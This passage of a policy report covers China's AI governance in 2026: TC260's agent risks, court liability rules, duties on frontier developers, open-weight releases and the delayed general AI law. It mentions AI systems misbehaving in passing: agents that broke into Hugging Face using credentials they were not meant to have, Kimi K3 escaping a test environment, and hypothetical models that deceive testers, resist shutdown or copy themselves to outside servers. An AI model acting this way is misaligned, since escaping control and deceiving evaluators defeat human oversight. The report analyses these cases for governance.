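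Binding requirements may follow in some sectors, since the agencies support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, though these will take time. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agents that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. It prioritized six of the standards for the next one or two years, so even those may not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

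### TC260's agent risk framework

In September TC260 added a risk management framework for agents to version 3.0 of its safety framework, as Appendix 2. The appendix takes up nine pages in Chinese and is much longer than the one on grading risks. The main text of the safety framework sorts the risks into four groups, which the shop owner's agent can illustrate.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | What it could mean for the shop owner |
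|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation, too much access | The agent uses her password to open the payroll |
| Reasoning and planning | Misread instructions, drifting from the task, a hijacked goal | She asks it to clear the backlog, and it deletes unpaid invoices |
| Use of tools | Hijacked or poisoned tools, false data, overload | A fake plug-in supplies a fraudster's bank details |
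| Memory | Distorted, polluted or stolen memories | A false note planted in March redirects a payment in June |

Most of these failures come from an attacker, a careless setup or a misunderstanding. Companies can reduce them with familiar methods such as narrow permissions and checks on plug-ins. TC260 deals separately with agents that break rules on their own initiative to finish a task.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that catastrophic warnings about agents are sometimes overstated. They argue that the scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down. This argument is convincing for the shop owner's agent, because the bank could refuse every payment above 5,000 yuan whatever the agent tried. It is less convincing for the most capable models. The agents that broke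 into Hugging Face obtained credentials they were not meant to have, so their developer's restrictions had already failed. Limits on access and spending work only if the agent cannot change the systems that enforce them, and a model that is good at hacking can change more of those systems.

### Who pays when an agent does damage

The Supreme People's Court answered Toh's question more fully in its 7 September 2026 opinion on AI disputes. It had begun drafting the opinion's 24 articles in 2025. The court explained when it announced the opinion that it had applied the Civil Code and other existing statutes to AI because China has no dedicated AI law.

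Judges needed the guidance because Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes, as Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. One court found a company not liable for its chatbot's "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. Another held a provider liable after an AI invented a criminal accusation, according to the court newspaper's article *Technology Is Not an "Exemption Card"* (2026).

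Article 3 makes fault the general rule. Unless a law expressly provides otherwise, people and companies are liable for harm involving AI only if they were at fault. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *Rule Translation*, lists what judges should consider when they decide how much care a developer, provider or user owed:

- the setting in which people used the system;
- how autonomous it was;
- how transparent the technology and the information about it were;
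- the potential risk and how many people it could affect;
- whether it was technically possible to prevent the harm.

Autonomy is one of several factors, with no fixed weight. Suppose the shop owner's agent pays a forged invoice. If she checked the invoice and approved the payment, a judge might reasonably put most of the blame on her. If the agent was designed to pay without asking, she had little chance to catch the mistake, and the developer should have taken more care. The judge could then ask whether a simple check on new bank accounts would have stopped the payment. On this reasoning, a developer has a greater duty to prevent mistakes when its agent acts without the user's approval.

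Driverless cars and other physical AI products face stricter rules under product liability, where a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect even if it was not careless. To decide whether a product was defective, judges consider its purpose, its ability to learn on its own and how much control the user had. If a car only assists with driving, its driver, manufacturer and seller share liability. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, told another edition of *News 1+1* that each pays according to its responsibility, or equally if nobody can separate their shares. This was already the rule in Article 1172 of the Civil Code, which the court applied to these cars.

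Sun defends the milder rule for generative AI by arguing that the technology mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone. That argument fits chatbots better than agents, because a single model could both steer a warehouse robot and manage a company's accounts. A worker injured by the robot would have to prove a defect, but a company whose accounts the model wiped would have to prove that someone was careless, and often only the developer has the evidence. Wen Yuheng said on *News 1+1* a week later that agents' actions online now affect the physical world, which makes Sun's distinction harder to defend.

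The court's judicial committee wanted to curb the profit motive of developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety. Shen, by contrast, said the biggest dispute during drafting was whether rules would hold back innovation, and that the fault principle protects companies that have done nothing wrong. Article 3 can serve both aims, depending on how much care judges demand. A committee member called the opinion a "normative document", which ranks below a formal judicial interpretation, but lower courts are likely to follow it.

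Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary losses such as the forged invoice, but it does much less to prevent the dangers TC260 warns about. A model that deceives its testers inside a laboratory has not yet harmed anyone who could sue, and the damage from a catastrophe could far exceed the developer's assets. Duties covering those dangers therefore have to apply before the harm occurs.

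### What a frontier developer must do

Chinese rules contain few such duties for the most capable models. Zhang Linghan discussed this in a 2026 interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises. China does not require regular red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Its regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

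| Subject | What developers must do | What they do not have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Test a model's content before launching it to the public | Show how well it can hack, help make weapons or deceive people |
| Adversarial testing | Refuse-or-answer tests for a public chatbot | Repeat red-teaming as the model changes |
| Incident reports | Report serious network incidents and illegal output | Report a near miss in a laboratory |
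| Outside evaluation | Answer officials' questions during a filing | Give independent testers access |
| Emergency plans | Prepare for cyberattacks and network failures | Plan for a model that resists shutdown |
| Ethics review | Have a committee review AI projects before they proceed | Publish the committee's findings |
| Release of weights | Follow export controls where they apply | Keep a model private above a set level of capability |

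Incident-reporting rules written for networks miss some AI failures. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, network operators must report relatively serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. If a Chinese model broke into another company's servers, someone would probably have to report it. But if an engineer stopped the model in time after it found a way out of its test environment, there might be no serious network incident to report, even though other laboratories and the regulator would need to know about the failure. On CNR, Tang Ning of an industry alliance for cybersecurity suggested that trade associations pass incident information on to users and security companies, but that depends on developers disclosing it first.

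Developers can also avoid independent scrutiny. Under Chinese standards, The Straits Times reports, developers can commission safety assessments from third parties, and outside bodies and researchers are expected to test open models. A company that keeps its strongest model closed and does not offer it to the public may therefore face no outside test. The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law, which *AI Safety in China* took as a sign of continued official attention, commits the state to better monitoring and supervision of AI risks but sets no specific tests for developers to pass.

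Ethics review is the main requirement that can apply to a model before release. A laboratory training an agent to improve its own code should in principle have to explain to its ethics committee how people will keep control of it. But the committee may be the only body that hears the explanation, and members without technical training would struggle to judge it.

Zhang's informal system could have advantages. Few Chinese companies can train a frontier model, and officials know them well. A phone call could be faster than a statutory report, and engineers might speak more freely if their words won't be published. The system works only if engineers notice the problem, their managers let them report it, and officials understand what they hear. A legal duty to report would make silence riskier for the company, even if the first warning still came by phone.

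### What companies do voluntarily

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to red-team their models, manage risks throughout development, be more open about safety and support research on frontier risks. The commitments go further than Chinese law on adversarial testing, but a company that breaks them faces no penalty, and outsiders have little information for checking compliance.

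The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, offers a partial check. It works with the same alliance and invites companies to register their models for tests. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high. ChinAI notes that CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models. A bank choosing a coding model might therefore not find out which two were high-risk, and their developers would feel little pressure to improve.

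CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also tested DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Six percent of the reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new kind of content risk. This test, like the CAC's, was about what a model says. CAICT's 2026 programme adds tests of AI phones, platforms for developing models, and how much coding AI does by itself. The coding tests could help regulators judge how close developers are to AI that improves itself.

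Some companies have become more careful about releases. Concordia AI reported that by September 2026 Zhipu had begun a staged release of its GLM-5.3 model. In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually, for instance from selected testers to paying customers and then to everyone. It can stop if something goes wrong, unless it has already published the weights. In October Concordia AI also reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot AI had restricted the use of its Kimi models for hacking. These steps are encouraging, but they are voluntary, and a company under pressure from a rival can drop them.

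The most systematic public evidence on Chinese frontier models comes from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor, a platform that tests models from several countries. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each danger, it combines tests of a model's capabilities with tests of how safely it behaves to produce a Risk Index. A model that knows a lot about pathogens and readily shares that knowledge gets a higher index than an equally knowledgeable model that reliably refuses.

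An earlier report, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, tracked the highest risk index that any model had reached. Over a year, this record rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risk, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemical risk. It reflects only the worst model and never falls, so it can rise while most developers improve. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell in some areas, which shows that Chinese developers can reduce these risks when they work on them.

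The results for 2026 are more worrying. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control, the risk that had risen most in the earlier report, had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the monitor in Shanghai on 19 July, and by 12 August it was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may measure some things differently, so the August rise is not directly comparable with the earlier percentages. An index three times as high also does not mean that an accident is three times as likely.

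Concordia AI has no power to demand access to an unreleased model or to stop a launch. But it has joined TC260's new working group on AI safety, which gives it a way to turn its tests into standards. If the CAC then required companies to pass those standards before release, China would have the test for dangerous capabilities that its rules now lack.

### Models that nobody can recall

Most of the controls discussed so far assume that the developer can change the model or switch it off. This is not true of open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for coding websites, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The next day, Xi told the Shanghai conference to seize a "rare, historic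 opportunity to encourage open-source".

Open-weight models have safety benefits. Researchers can study them without asking the developer, and a hospital can adapt one and keep patients' data on its own machines. TC260 criticises closed models because one company sets their safety rules, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. Hugging Face relied on an open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in it suffered.

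TC260 also recognises the dangers of open models. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy when someone finds a flaw. The agencies behind the agent guidelines proposed recalls for sensitive sectors, but a company can only recall a service it still runs. It can ask people to delete a downloaded model but cannot ensure that they do. Collingridge expected controlling a technology late to be slow and costly, but once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot regain control at all.

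Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the month before the model got around the test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so the finding came too late to influence the decision to release it.

Kimi K3's size offers some protection for now. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, about ninety times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Criminals would have to rent or steal expensive equipment, and cloud companies could look out for suspicious customers. Governments and large criminal groups could still run the model privately. Developers also keep getting similar abilities out of smaller models, so this protection will weaken.

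The court's opinion may reduce developers' legal reasons for caution. The court newspaper's *People First, AI for Good* (2026) says that a person who offers code modules free as open source and publicly explains their functions and safety risks may be found not liable for infringement. Shen justified the exemption partly by saying that people who give software away cannot control what happens to it later. This reasoning is fair to a student who shares a small tool, but it would also excuse the developer of a frontier model, whose release is risky because the developer cannot control it afterward. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as "code modules", and courts could avoid the problem by deciding that they do not.

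Beijing also has economic and diplomatic reasons to favour open models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open models help widen the market for Chinese AI chips and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that people who build on Chinese technology may come to view China more favourably. It infers from the release of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 that officials did not see openly distributing any of them as an unacceptable risk.

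That inference is reasonable, since the Chinese state could have stopped the releases. But officials may have accepted the risk without measuring it. The filing rules would not have required Moonshot to tell them how well Kimi K3 could escape from a test environment, so they may not have known about that danger.

There are signs that the policy could change. According to the longer version of Wen's interview, Framework 3.0 prohibits some ways of downloading and using open models, though this puts the burden on users after release. Concordia AI wrote in late October that China's new export controls on AI were not the end of open weights. The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (*fenji guanli*), in which treatment depends on risk.

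A tiered system could exempt small models and require the most capable ones to pass independent tests for hacking, weapons and loss-of-control risks before their developers publish the weights. Developers could still offer a model that failed through their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and withdraw it. The hard part would be choosing the threshold. If it were too low, it would burden universities and small companies whose models pose little danger. If it were too high, a dangerous model might be released untested and copied onto computers all over the world.

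## The general AI law that China has not passed

Mandatory tests for frontier models, backed by a licence, would need a stronger legal basis than the CAC's rules can provide. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create a licence by departmental rule, which is probably one reason the review of chatbots is formally a "filing". A general AI law could create licences, set its own penalties and cover models that never reach the public. The government began promising such a law in 2023, but by early December 2026 it had not published a draft.

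### Three and a half years of promises

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council "quietly announced" that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among the bills to prepare for the legislature. Such a listing has no deadline. Singer and Sheehan found that China delayed the law in this period and instead made incremental changes to its existing rules.

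| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council | Prepare a draft AI law |
| July 2024 | Party leadership | Build a system for supervising AI safety |
| 2025 | NPC | AI legislation in the annual plan |
| March 2026 | Justice minister He Rong | Speed up research on AI legislation this year |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council | Speed up "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development |
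| 11 May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee | Research and drafting; deliberation if circumstances allow |
| 3 November 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission | Speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation |

In July 2024, the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, issued a decision calling on China to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Some observers expected a government body for frontier AI safety to follow, but Singer and Sheehan note that months went by without clear signs of one. The decision raised the political importance of AI safety, but it did not oblige the legislature to pass a law, because ministries can build such a system without one, using filings, standards and monitoring.

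In the two plans of 11 May 2026 that *Legal Daily* quotes, the State Council wanted to speed up legislation, while the Standing Committee asked "relevant parties" to get on with research and drafting and said it would schedule a debate depending on the circumstances. Since the Standing Committee controls its own agenda, its more cautious wording is the better guide to when a bill might arrive. Both plans referred to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI rather than an "AI law", and that title would suit either a law promoting the industry or one restraining it.

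News reports have sometimes made the law sound closer than it is. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site IT Home promised a faster AI law in its headline about a briefing by the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. But the remarks it quoted from the agency's spokesman were about monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which can all exist without a statute.

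Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, made the clearest recent statement on 3 November. According to Caixin, Wang said that China would first sum up its experience of governing AI and speed up work on a basic law that would serve as the main structure of its AI legislation. Separate laws would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The planning agency's main concern is growth, so if it leads the drafting, the law may contain more support for the industry than one written by the CAC or Chen Yixin, who wants specific laws against security risks.

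Three days later the Standing Committee closed a session at which it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It had considered a draft of the corruption law only ten weeks earlier. At the same session it ratified the agreement founding WAICO, an international organisation for AI cooperation, less than four months after the signing in Shanghai. China's legislature has not yet debated a general AI law.

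These votes show that the legislature can act quickly once the leadership agrees on a text. An AI law could be harder to pass because it would divide powers among many more ministries and affect a much larger industry. Bills usually become law six to fourteen months after their first reading, so one introduced in early 2027 would probably pass between mid-2027 and spring 2028.

### Article 20 and other substitutes

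The nearest thing to a general AI law is a single article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. Article 20 is the first provision in a Chinese statute to deal with AI governance directly. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*, translates its first paragraph, which commits the state to:

- support research on AI theory and on key technologies such as algorithms;
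- develop training data, computing power and other infrastructure;
- improve ethical norms;
- strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision;
- promote the use and healthy development of AI.

Every clause of Article 20 has the state as its subject, and the article commits the state to better risk monitoring. If a laboratory found that its unreleased model had tried to copy itself to an outside server, the article would not require the laboratory to report the incident, stop the training or let anyone inspect the model. It also sets no penalty for keeping quiet. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* concludes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies but gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

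That basis has some value because departmental rules need support from a higher-level measure, and the CAC can now cite a statute that mentions AI and provides for stronger supervision. But a general commitment to supervise is weak support for a specific duty, such as giving outside testers access to a model before launch. A company could reasonably object that the legislature never decided to impose that duty.

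Zou Xuegeng, the legal scholar whose *Guangming Daily* article Cowhig translated, thinks the provision strikes the right balance. In Zou's reading, it treats AI neither simply as a danger to contain nor as a privileged field exempt from regulation. That is a fair description of its aims, but three of its five commitments are about building or spreading AI, and the two about risk leave the details to later rules.

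Lawmakers are also writing some of what a general AI law might cover into other statutes. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Standing Committee considered in August 2026, sets out who is responsible when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Ministries had previously dealt with this only through non-binding guidance. *People's Daily* reports that the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the violation. Driverless cars would also have to pass a test on following traffic rules before registration.

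The same draft would ban platforms from using algorithms to force or tolerate illegal driving by their workers. Nearly six years before the draft, *Renwu* had reported on delivery riders running red lights. Departmental rules addressed the problem in 2022, but a statutory ban would involve the traffic police and carry more weight in court.

Courts have filled some of the gap, since judges cannot refuse a case just because no AI law exists. A commentary in *The Beijing News* highlights two useful parts of the Supreme People's Court's September opinion. A person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake can ask for a quick order to stop it if delay would cause harm hard to repair. And if a company refuses without good reason to hand over its records, the court may accept the other side's claim that the records would have hurt the company's case. The second rule reduces one of the main difficulties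 of suing an AI developer, that the developer usually holds the evidence.

Existing law sometimes covers a new practice. In April 2026 many Chinese internet users were outraged by news that a company had turned a former employee into an AI "digital human" that kept working. Wu Xuan, a legal scholar in Shanghai, told *Procuratorate Daily*, the prosecutors' newspaper, that the employee's face, voice and distinctive way of speaking are personal information, so the company needed consent, a requirement that predates ChatGPT.

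An illustrator whose pictures a company has used to train a model is in a weaker position. The Interim Measures for generative AI forbid infringing intellectual property in training, but they don't specify whether training on a copyrighted picture counts as infringement. The lawyer Zeng Lin explained in the same article that a court can use the Measures to judge how careful a company should have been, but that, as a departmental rule, they are not a direct legal basis for deciding who has infringed a copyright. Only a change to copyright law, a judicial interpretation or leading cases could settle the question, so issuing the Measures first did not resolve it.

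Local legislatures are also experimenting with AI laws. In October 2026 the state news magazine *Liaowang* described local AI legislation as a useful trial that prepares for more forward-looking rules on AI safety. Local trials suit driverless taxis, which stay within a city, much better than frontier models, which a company can train in one province and offer everywhere.

### What the scholars would put in the law

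While officials prepared, legal scholars wrote at least four complete drafts. None has legal force.

| Draft | Date | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | 2023 | One AI regulator, licences for high-risk activities, separate duties for foundation models |
| Scholars' draft, China University of Political Science and Law | 2024 | Duties matched to risk, stricter governance of advanced AI, fuller rules on liability |
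| AI Basic Law 1.0, Nanjing University | April 2026 | A short law of principles, with detailed rules to follow |
| Expert draft 1.0, Zhejiang University | October 2026 | Users' rights, fewer overlapping and pre-launch procedures, lighter burdens on small companies |

The drafts differ most sharply over whether companies should need permission. The Model AI Law would require a licence for high-risk activities. Caixin reports that the Zhejiang scholars were responding to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch, so their draft moves away from requiring permission.

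The complaints are partly justified. A company with an AI companion that speaks in a cloned voice has to consider the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, labeling, companions and ethics review. If the character also has a face, a draft rule on digital humans may soon apply. A single law could merge several of these procedures and keep all the protections. But a law that only removed steps before launch would weaken the only stage at which Chinese regulators reliably examine a public model.

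The China University of Political Science and Law draft is the most explicit about risk tiers, since it matches duties to the danger a system poses. TC260's frameworks use similar grading, but breaking a duty set by law could bring a penalty. The Model AI Law also separates high-risk activities from the rest, and it could achieve much the same result through licensing if it defined "high-risk" well.

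Both of these older drafts single out the most capable systems. The Model AI Law sets duties for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. Legal 500 describes the other draft as strengthening the governance of "advanced AI systems". The two categories overlap but are not the same. A small foundation model that runs on a phone poses little risk of escaping human control. An advanced agent that a laboratory uses only to write its own code might pose a great deal of risk, even though it has no outside customers.

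According to Concordia AI, the Nanjing draft instead offers a short list of principles as a basis for more specific rules. A law of this kind would be easier to pass and slower to go out of date. It would also leave the hardest choices, such as which models need testing, to the ministries that have so far avoided them. The law's value would depend on whether it gave a particular regulator the power, and preferably the duty, to write the specific rules by a fixed date.

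A general law is less urgently needed to settle liability now that the Supreme People's Court has set out when developers, providers and users are at fault. But a statute could go further than judges can by requiring developers of the most dangerous systems to pay for harm even when they are not at fault, or to carry insurance, so that victims would not have to prove a developer was careless.

The drafts also suggest that academic opinion may have shifted as the market grew. In 2023, scholars at the state's leading social science academy wanted licences and a dedicated regulator. By October 2026, when the CAC's register listed more than 1,200 generative AI services, the newest draft was meant to reduce paperwork. Two drafts from different institutions don't establish a trend, but a ministry that wants a light law can now cite academic support for it.

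### The case for small steps

The best-known defence of China's method is Zhang Linghan's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), which argues that a "small, fast and targeted approach" lets governance keep pace with technology while leaving room for innovation. Regulators wait until a use of AI causes a concrete problem, write a rule for that use, and build the next rule on the last. Zhang traces this pattern from recommendation algorithms to AI companions.

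Zhang doesn't oppose a general law, but argues that narrow rules should come first because regulators learn from them what the general law needs to contain. The article describes the current approach as a transition towards "a more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework", and Zhang's university produced the second of the scholars' drafts.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, supports the same order in a July 2026 interview with *Legal Daily*. He argues that AI's uses are so varied that one law covering all of them would contain only empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local pilot programs can supply examples for a national law. He thinks the legislature should pass that law once people understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work.

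The last two of Zhi's conditions are reasonable, and China can meet them by studying its own companies and regulators. The first is a problem because, taken literally, it could delay the law indefinitely. The faster AI changes, the longer the law would have to wait, and if AI keeps changing quickly, people may never understand its development well enough.

Zhi also admits that the present rules lack authority. In *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), China Daily's English version of the interview, one priority for the next three to five years is to move the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments into higher-level legislation, so that they are easier to enforce. On that timetable, some of the system's main safeguards could remain in departmental rules until 2031.

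Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, suggests a way to avoid choosing between speed and legal rank. Dai wants the law to focus on which values everyone in the industry must consider, who makes each kind of decision and by what procedure. Such a law could, for example, name the regulator for frontier models, give it the power to demand tests and require it to revise those tests every year. The tests would change with the technology while the regulator's authority stayed the same. This seems better than either a detailed statute or a series of narrow rules, though it would force ministries to settle who is in charge.

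Zhang's article appeared in April 2026, so there has been little time to test its argument. Labelling is the best example in its favour. The deep synthesis rule introduced a general duty to label, the 2025 measures added a common technical standard, and by April 2026 the CAC was penalising ByteDance for poor labelling. At each step, regulators used what they had learnt from the one before.

AI companions are a weaker example. The new rule, which Zhang calls timely, took effect more than three years after MiniMax withdrew its companion app over pornographic content. When AI agents spread in early 2026, officials responded within about two months, but with guidelines that carry no penalties. China has seldom regulated a new kind of product both quickly and with binding rules.

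The main limitation of this approach comes from regulators acting on "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios", which Zhang presents as a strength. The first misleading videos do limited damage and show the regulator what to fix, but the first serious case of a model escaping its developers' control might be the disaster. Zhang has elsewhere described informal oversight of frontier laboratories, which is what one would expect from a system that waits for visible harm before writing a rule.

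### Angela Zhang's warning about leniency

Angela Zhang argued in early 2024, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, that China's AI rules were much more lenient than they looked. She wrote that the Interim Measures and local AI laws offered "little protective value to the Chinese public" and served mainly to signal to companies, investors and local governments that Beijing wanted the industry to grow. Many foreign commentators in 2023 had worried instead that strict rules would hold back Chinese AI.

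She argues that this is because the Chinese state has too many interests in AI to regulate it strictly. It sets AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with government data and buys their products. A strict rule on facial recognition, for instance, could reduce the value of the state's investments and raise the cost of its own surveillance. American chip controls and a weak economy gave it further reasons to regulate lightly. The social harms of AI, such as lost jobs and discrimination, had not yet become a serious threat to political stability.

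She predicted that leniency might give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, and might also create regulatory lags that "could escalate into AI-induced accidents and even disasters".

The first has held up fairly well. By 2026 Chinese companies were producing the strongest open-weight models in the world, and the filing system had not kept new chatbots off the market. It is hard to say how much lenient rules contributed. Chinese companies also had skilled engineers, a huge home market and state support, and American developers had no national licensing law to slow them down either.

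Her description of the rules as offering little protection has held up less well, because China later added labels, limits on companions for minors and fines for endangering a user's health. These measures protect ordinary people even where enforcement is patchy. Regulators were also strict in some cases in 2023. She herself notes that they told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT, and that Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store just before the Interim Measures took effect. The leniency she describes applied mainly to Chinese companies that accepted political controls.

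The second prediction remains open. No AI disaster in China has become public, but several years without one don't prove that the risk she warned of was small. The best-documented escape of 2026 involved an American company's internal model, and Chinese leniency did not cause it. But regulation does lag behind frontier models, as she expected, since Chinese developers still have no legal duty to test an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities.

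Her argument also gives reason to doubt that a general law would solve the problem. If the state avoids strict rules because it invests in AI and buys it, it will still have those interests when ministries draft the law. Zhi says the law should emphasize encouraging innovation and remove obstacles to AI's development. Such a law would end the complaint that China has no AI law but would change little for frontier developers.

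### Confidence, growth and control

Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argue that the promised law has moved forward and back because Chinese leaders tighten control over AI when they believe the country's technology and economy are strong, and loosen it when they feel vulnerable.

| Period | View of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
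| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US or ahead in key areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; first AI rules; growing talk of a general law |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rule on generative AI; general law delayed |
| Early 2025 onwards | Strong again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Uncertain, with early signs of more control |

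This fits the history of the law well. Interest in a comprehensive statute grew when leaders thought China was ahead in AI, and the law was delayed when they thought it was behind. It also fits the CAC's softening of its 2023 draft on generative AI. Singer and Sheehan also identify a mechanism, which is that the planning agency gained a larger role in checking whether new regulations would harm the economy or business confidence. A strict AI law would have faced the same check.

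The first period does not fit the pattern well. Growth was steady at about 6.5 percent, yet leaders regulated AI lightly because they thought the technology was still catching up. This suggests that confidence in the technology matters more than the economy. With only two factors and four periods, the pattern could also easily be a coincidence. Regulators had little reason to write rules on deepfakes before deepfakes were common, whatever they thought of China's position.

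Singer and Sheehan offer another possible reason for the easing after 2022. A social media post can reach millions of people at once, but a chatbot answers one user at a time, so if it says something forbidden about Taiwan, the damage to the party's control of information is limited. On this view, officials relaxed partly because they had learnt that chatbots were less politically dangerous than they had feared. That would be a sensible response to evidence and would not depend on national confidence.

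Their July 2025 forecast was cautious because the two factors had diverged for the first time in recent years. Chinese AI looked strong after DeepSeek's success, but the economy was weak, and investment in Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year. They saw early signs of tighter control and thought an improving economy would encourage further tightening.

China has tightened regulation since then. It has added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, regulated AI companions, with fines for violations, and run large campaigns against unlabelled content and products not filed with regulators. Trivium China (2026) noted that regulation, ethics and governance featured more prominently in Xi's July speech in Shanghai. But officials also softened the companion rule, promoted AI agents before there were binding rules for them and kept supporting open-weight models. The tightening has mostly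 affected products that the public uses, and the developers of the strongest models have kept much of their freedom.

The theory predicts a mixed result when conditions are mixed, which makes it hard to prove wrong. An official draft of the AI law would be a better test. If the draft imposed licences or compulsory testing on frontier developers while the economy was still weak, confidence in Chinese technology would look like the stronger influence. If it mostly promised data, computing power and fewer procedures, economic worries would be the more likely explanation, and Angela Zhang's account of a state with too much invested in AI to restrain it would also gain support.

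## The dispute over slowing AI development

Chinese officials say that rules lag behind AI, and they have not yet published a draft of the general AI law they promised. Slower development would give officials time to catch up. But when the heads of leading American AI companies proposed a slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry complained of threat narratives and vicious competition, and state media described the idea as an attack on China.

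### What the Americans proposed

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September with a framework for slowing the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. He wanted laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators working inside laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.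 He opposes a general pause, so Chinese critics who attack a halt to AI are objecting to a stronger measure than he proposed.

In his September essay, Amodei also urged Washington to stop China from buying powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He wanted a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Four days earlier, three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". He also warned of "grave danger" to America and other countries if China took the lead in AI, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

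Anthropic already had a reputation in China for such views. On 14 May, while Donald Trump was in Beijing to meet Xi, the company had published a paper on competition with China. According to Fudan University's summary, the paper warned that Chinese laboratories could come within a few months of American models by using foreign data centres, distillation and gaps in export controls. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, called the timing inexplicable and complained that the company had advised Washington to slow China down instead of promoting dialogue.

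### The Chinese replies, from ministries to companies

The most authoritative reply came from the foreign ministry on 14 September, and it was narrower than many headlines suggested. CCTV's Chinese report shows that a journalist had asked the spokesperson Guo Jiakun about American companies' claims that Chinese AI threatens the United States. Guo objected to the portrayal of China as a danger and did not say whether AI should develop more slowly. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he appears to dismiss the American warnings about AI as "fear-mongering", but his words in Chinese were closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives".

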